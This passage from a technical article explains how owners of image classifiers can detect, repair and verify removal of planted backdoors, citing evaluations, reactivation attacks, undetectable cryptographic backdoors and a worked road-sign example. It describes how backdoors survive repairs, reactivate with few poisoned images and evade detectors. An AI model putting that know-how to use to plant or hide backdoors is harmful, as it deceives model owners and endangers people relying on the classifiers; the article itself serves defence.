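A successful repair costs some accuracy but, unlike most run-time protection, adds no delay and needs no upkeep.

| Defence | Access needed | Extra work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Inside of the network | Almost none per input | Triggers that keep activations near their usual range |
| MMDF | Inside of the network | A second network run per input | False alarms with a small clean set |
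| STRIP | Class probabilities | Ten or more predictions per input | Warping and source-specific triggers |
| FIRE | Inside of the network | A detector on every input, a correction on flagged ones | First flagged inputs and wrong flags |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | Weights | None after the repair | A surviving backdoor gives no warning |

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. A system that reads 100,000 signs a day with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 flags daily, and if people have to check the flags, they will soon stop looking carefully. The thresholds also need maintenance. They are based on clean images from a particular camera in particular conditions, so a new lens or the first snow can shift them, and an updated model needs new ones.

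Errors on the first triggered inputs matter most where a single mistake can cause serious harm. FIRE improves by the tenth image, but that is too late for a car that misreads the first altered stop sign. A few early errors may be acceptable in a photo-sorting service.

An owner who can change the weights should therefore repair the model first and add screening if the stakes justify it. If the weights have to stay fixed, MMDF has the best results of these methods against a range of triggers and doesn't need several attacks to learn from. Screening can also catch a real triggered input, which no repair can do, so the owner should save flagged images.

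## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

Researchers can measure how well a repair worked because they planted the trigger themselves. The classifier's owner has never seen the trigger, so they have to rely on how the method performed in other people's tests and on indirect tests of the repaired model.

### How repairs do in independent tests

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and adds more than 3,000 new experiments. It reports that 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, though in one passage it describes them as tested only on these two. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence.

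Their own experiments covered three datasets, four network designs and five attacks. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for two of the repair methods described earlier, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Training images poisoned | NAD: clean accuracy | NAD: attack success | I-BAU: clean accuracy | I-BAU: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 0.6% | 39.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 24.6% |
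| 1% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 20.5% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 26.2% |

Healthy models with no defence averaged about 80% accuracy, so NAD lowered a healthy model's accuracy by about 12 points and I-BAU lowered it by about 40. Both methods weakened the attacks, which succeeded about 74% of the time on undefended models. NAD cut the success rate of simple patch triggers to 1% or less, and most of the remaining successes came from harder attacks.

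Abad and colleagues also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. For most defences, clean accuracy hardly changed from run to run, but for more than half of them the attack success rate varied widely. An owner who repairs a model once gets one attack success rate from that range, but can see only the clean accuracy.

On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Clean accuracy was 0.1% after NAD, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and 1% to 2% after I-BAU. Only META-SIFT worked well, with clean accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate of at most 1.4%. However, it picks out clean examples from the training set before training begins, so an owner without the training data can't use it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also only about 12%.

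These tests used the default settings in each method's published code, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates how well several defences work. An owner who saw 0.1% accuracy would try other settings. Wu and Wang's idea of choosing settings on a planted backdoor can also be used to test the repair. If the repair doesn't remove the planted backdoor, the owner has little reason to trust it against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

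### Backdoors that lie dormant

Even a measured attack success rate near zero can mislead. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, asked whether repaired models had lost the backdoor or had only stopped responding to the original trigger. They identified the units that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, A. Then they gave triggered images to A, to the repaired model D and to a clean model C, and compared the activations of those units. If *S*(D, A) is the similarity between D and A in one layer, their backdoor existence coefficient is

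average over layers of [ *S*(D, A) − *S*(C, A) ] / [ *S*(A, A) − *S*(C, A) ]

The coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model, A. Suppose that in one layer the clean model's similarity to A is 0.3 and the repaired model's is 0.8. A's similarity to itself is 1, so the layer's value is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. On triggered images, these units in the repaired model therefore still behave more like the backdoored model's than the clean model's.

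The coefficient stayed high after several repairs that brought the attack success rate close to zero. Similar activations alone don't prove that the backdoor could work again, but Zhu, Liang and Wu also reactivated it in repaired models, including some whose weights they treated as hidden from the attacker. The owner can't compute the coefficient because it requires triggered images and a clean model.

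Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for traces of the backdoor differently, by briefly training repaired models on a small dataset that included a few poisoned images. A clean model learned almost nothing of the backdoor from so few examples. In models repaired with ANP, the attack success rate rose back to about 82%, and in those repaired with FST, another fine-tuning method, to about 85%. The test used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, so a firm that keeps updating a repaired model could bring the backdoor back with new data that would be harmless to a clean model.

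An attacker who cannot change the weights may also succeed. In a second test by Min and colleagues, an attacker who could only query the repaired models raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. When the attacker had prepared for a repair method other than the one used, the rate reached only 32%. Keeping the repair method secret therefore helps the owner a little.

### Moving further from the backdoored model

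To explain why the backdoor returns so easily, Min and colleagues examined the models that lie between the backdoored weights *W*₀ and the repaired weights *W*₁:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·*W*₀ + *t*·*W*₁

For the usual repairs, moving a little more than halfway back towards *W*₀ was enough to restore an attack success rate above 20%. For a model repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, which an owner can't do, the rate was still 2% or less at the same point on its path. The usual repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored model.

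Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), fine-tunes on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, but computes each gradient at a point slightly back towards *W*₀:

*W* ← *W* − *η*·∇*L*( *W* + *ρ*·(*W*₀ − *W*)/‖*W*₀ − *W*‖ )

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ρ* is the distance back. The backdoor is more active at that point, so the gradient there still acts against it even when it no longer appears in the current model. In the next table, "retraining" means the same brief training with a few poisoned images.

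| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after PAM | Attack success after PAM | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% → 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1% → 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Min and colleagues write that the average after retraining was below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their own results give 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet, which is still far better than 82%.

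PAM depends on a reconstructed trigger that resembles the real one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FT-SAM, show when this fails. When they used BTI-DBF, the method that supplies PAM's triggers, as a repair, a clean-label attack called Narcissus still worked 81% of the time. Such attacks tie the backdoor closely to the target class's ordinary features, so a search has trouble separating the two. Their own method, BI-BAU, looks for image changes that activate the backdoor while leaving the picture's ordinary content intact, and trains the model to ignore them. It was the only method in their comparison to keep attack success low for every attack, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.3 points. As with most repairs, only the group that designed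 it has reported testing it so far.

### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean images works partly because nothing in ordinary training preserves the response to a trigger that never appears. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) studies backdoors that rely on features found in ordinary images, so training on clean data keeps those features in use. Its main test was distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the suspect one on clean images. The success rates of four older attacks fell below 1% in the distilled model, while those of the new backdoors stayed between 95% and 99%.

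The study also tested standard repairs on ImageNet classifiers, using 1% of the training data. The backdoor had two versions, one tied to a small patch of the image and one to the whole image. The table shows the attack success rate after each repair.

| Backdoor and network | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | SAU | Channel-Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
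| Whole image, ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 97.3% | 65.7% | 97.0% |
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Patch, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 50.8% | 95.5% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning almost removed the whole-image backdoor from the smaller network but had no effect on it in the larger one. Channel-Lipschitz pruning completely removed the patch backdoor but barely weakened the whole-image one. None of the tested defenses is safe to rely on if the owner doesn't know which backdoor is present. The new attack isn't the only one that can survive fine-tuning, since an ordinary blended trigger still worked 99.9% of the time on ResNet-50. The study assumes that the attacker controls training, and it covers only image models with digitally altered inputs.

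### What no test can find

So far the failures have been those of particular methods, and a better test might avoid them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that in some cases no better test exists. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honestly trained model) ≈ 0

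In the terms used earlier for detectors, the detection rate *s* equals the false-alarm rate *f*. When *s* = *f*, the formula for the probability of a backdoor after a test gives *π*, the probability before the test. An owner who put that probability at 10% before the test would still put it at 10% afterward, whatever the result.

The paper has two main constructions. The first can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer confirm who sent a message. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot find any input on which the altered model and the original differ, but this guarantee does not cover an owner who can inspect the weights. The second construction hides the backdoor from such an owner, even one who also has the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. However, the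 proof applies only to simple models built on random features, including a network with one hidden layer, and not to the deep networks that most owners have.

Both constructions rest on cryptographic assumptions. The signatures must be impossible to forge in practice, and the proofs for random-feature models assume that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, have no efficient solution. Most cryptographers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The signature-based backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

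An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. Such an attacker can plant only a trigger that the model can learn to recognise from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The result concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting or removing the backdoor. The owner usually has no triggered examples, which is another reason to save images that a run-time screen flags.

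### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor that no test can detect. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, *g*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. Then for any *u*,

*g*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *u*) − *g*(*u*)

The owner can therefore get the answer for *x* without giving *x* to the model. Say the correct function is 3*x* and the attacker has made the model return −50 when *x* = 4. The owner picks a random number, such as 10, and subtracts the model's answer for 10 from its answer for 14. This gives 42 − 30 = 12, the correct answer for 4. The attacker couldn't choose 14 or 10, because both depend on the owner's random number. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 90% of the time. The owner can repeat the calculation with other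 random numbers and take the median.

The real method has to choose random inputs that each look like ordinary ones, because the model may be accurate only on those, and allow for noise in the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. For Fourier-heavy functions, a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, they can produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

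This is consistent with the 2022 result that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one. The 2024 method uses no such test, but treats both models in the same way and ends up with nearly the same predictions for each. The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct labels, which the attacker does not choose, and it requires no assumptions about how the attacker built the backdoor.

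A road-sign classifier doesn't meet these conditions. If two photographs are added pixel by pixel, the correct label for the result doesn't follow from the labels of the originals, and nobody has found another relation that works. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a method of this kind can't work for every possible task, so it has to assume something about the labels. For now, the owner of an image classifier has to use imperfect tests to decide whether the backdoor is gone.

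### An acceptance procedure

The owner should set the limits for each check before running any of them, because it is tempting to relax a limit that a model has just failed to meet.

The first check is accuracy on images that played no part in detection or repair, class by class. For each class, the loss is

max( 0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair )

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 repair that left an attack success rate of 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. In each of three runs, however, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can offset. The classes that lost accuracy varied from repair to repair and were not always the target class, so the owner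 has to check them all.

Next, the owner runs a detector from a different family. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every backdoor defence relies on assumptions about the data or the attack, and can fail when they don't hold. The detector should also measure something the repair did not directly change. For example, Logit-Margin Repulsion lowers the suspect class's margin, which MM-BD measures, so a good MM-BD result afterwards is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Two detectors can still miss the same attack. In a small test by Abad and colleagues, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN both detected successful patch attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

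The owner should then search for triggers again from scratch. A model repaired by training on the old reconstructed trigger will resist that trigger, so the trigger's failure is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Experience from TrojAI favours trigger reconstruction for this step, though the programme mostly tested its detectors on unrepaired models. A backdoor that lies dormant after a repair may therefore be harder to find than published detection rates suggest.

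The deployed version needs the same checks. For a quantised model, the owner runs the trigger search on a full-precision copy of the rounded weights, as described earlier, then tests the quantised model with any triggers found. Repeating the repair with two or three random seeds is also worthwhile, because results vary between runs. The owner repeats all the checks after every update, even a small one on data they consider clean.

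The owner should reject the model if any of these is true:

- A class whose errors could hurt someone loses more accuracy than the limit allows, and another repair doesn't fix it.
- A detector still flags the class it flagged before, or a new search finds an unusually small trigger for any class.
- The checks pass for one run of the repair and fail for another.
- The vendor controlled the training and may be dishonest, and a single wrong answer could cause serious harm. No number of passed tests is enough in this case.

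### One classifier, two repairs

Suppose a city's roads department has inherited a classifier for ten kinds of road sign and uses it to catalogue street photographs. It has 50 clean images per class, divided as described earlier. Neural Cleanse gives the "speed limit" class a mask norm of 12, compared with a median of 60.5, which results in a score of 10.9. The department has no replacement model, so it repairs this one with FT-SAM and plans to deploy an 8-bit version.

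On the 200 images reserved for the final check, the original model gets 188 right and the repaired one 184. The old reconstructed trigger made the original model classify 176 of the 180 signs that weren't speed limits as speed limits, but it does this to only two with the repaired model. By the usual measures this is a good repair, but the score for yield signs has dropped from 19 out of 20 to 14. That drop could be partly chance, so the department photographs 60 more yield signs. Over all 80, the original model gets 76 right and the repaired one 58, a loss of 22.5 percentage points.

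The new trigger search also finds a problem. The mask norm for "speed limit" has risen from 12 to 41, but the other classes are still around 60, so that class scores 4.4. The repair has weakened the backdoor without removing it.

The department starts again from the original model, using a stronger disturbance and adding 30 of the new yield photographs to the repair set. It also takes 200 new photographs for the final check, because the old ones have influenced the choice of repair.

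| Check | Limit | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, 8-bit model | At most 3 points lost | 94.0% → 92.0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
| Largest loss in one class | At most 10 points | 22.5 points | 5 points |
| Old trigger's success rate | Below 5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MM-BD, p-value | Above 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| New trigger search, highest score for a small mask | Below 2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
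| Same search on the 8-bit weights | Below 2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The second repair passes every check, and two more runs with different seeds give similar results. How much this should reassure the department depends on numbers nobody has measured for repaired models. Suppose it thinks there was a 40% chance that the backdoor survived, and that the checks together would catch 60% of surviving backdoors and wrongly reject 10% of successful repairs. The chance that the backdoor is still there is then

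0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 23%

That may be acceptable for cataloguing photographs, especially if a person looks at every sign the model classifies as a speed limit, but it would be far too high for a car.

Six months later, the department fine-tunes the model on 3,000 photographs sent in by residents. Clean accuracy goes up by a point, but the mask norm for "speed limit" falls to 15, which gives a score of 10.2. The department withdraws the update and goes back to the version it had accepted. This time it has the training data, so it can search the 3,000 photographs for poisoned ones. If it finds any, it can copy the trigger onto clean images and measure the attack success rate.
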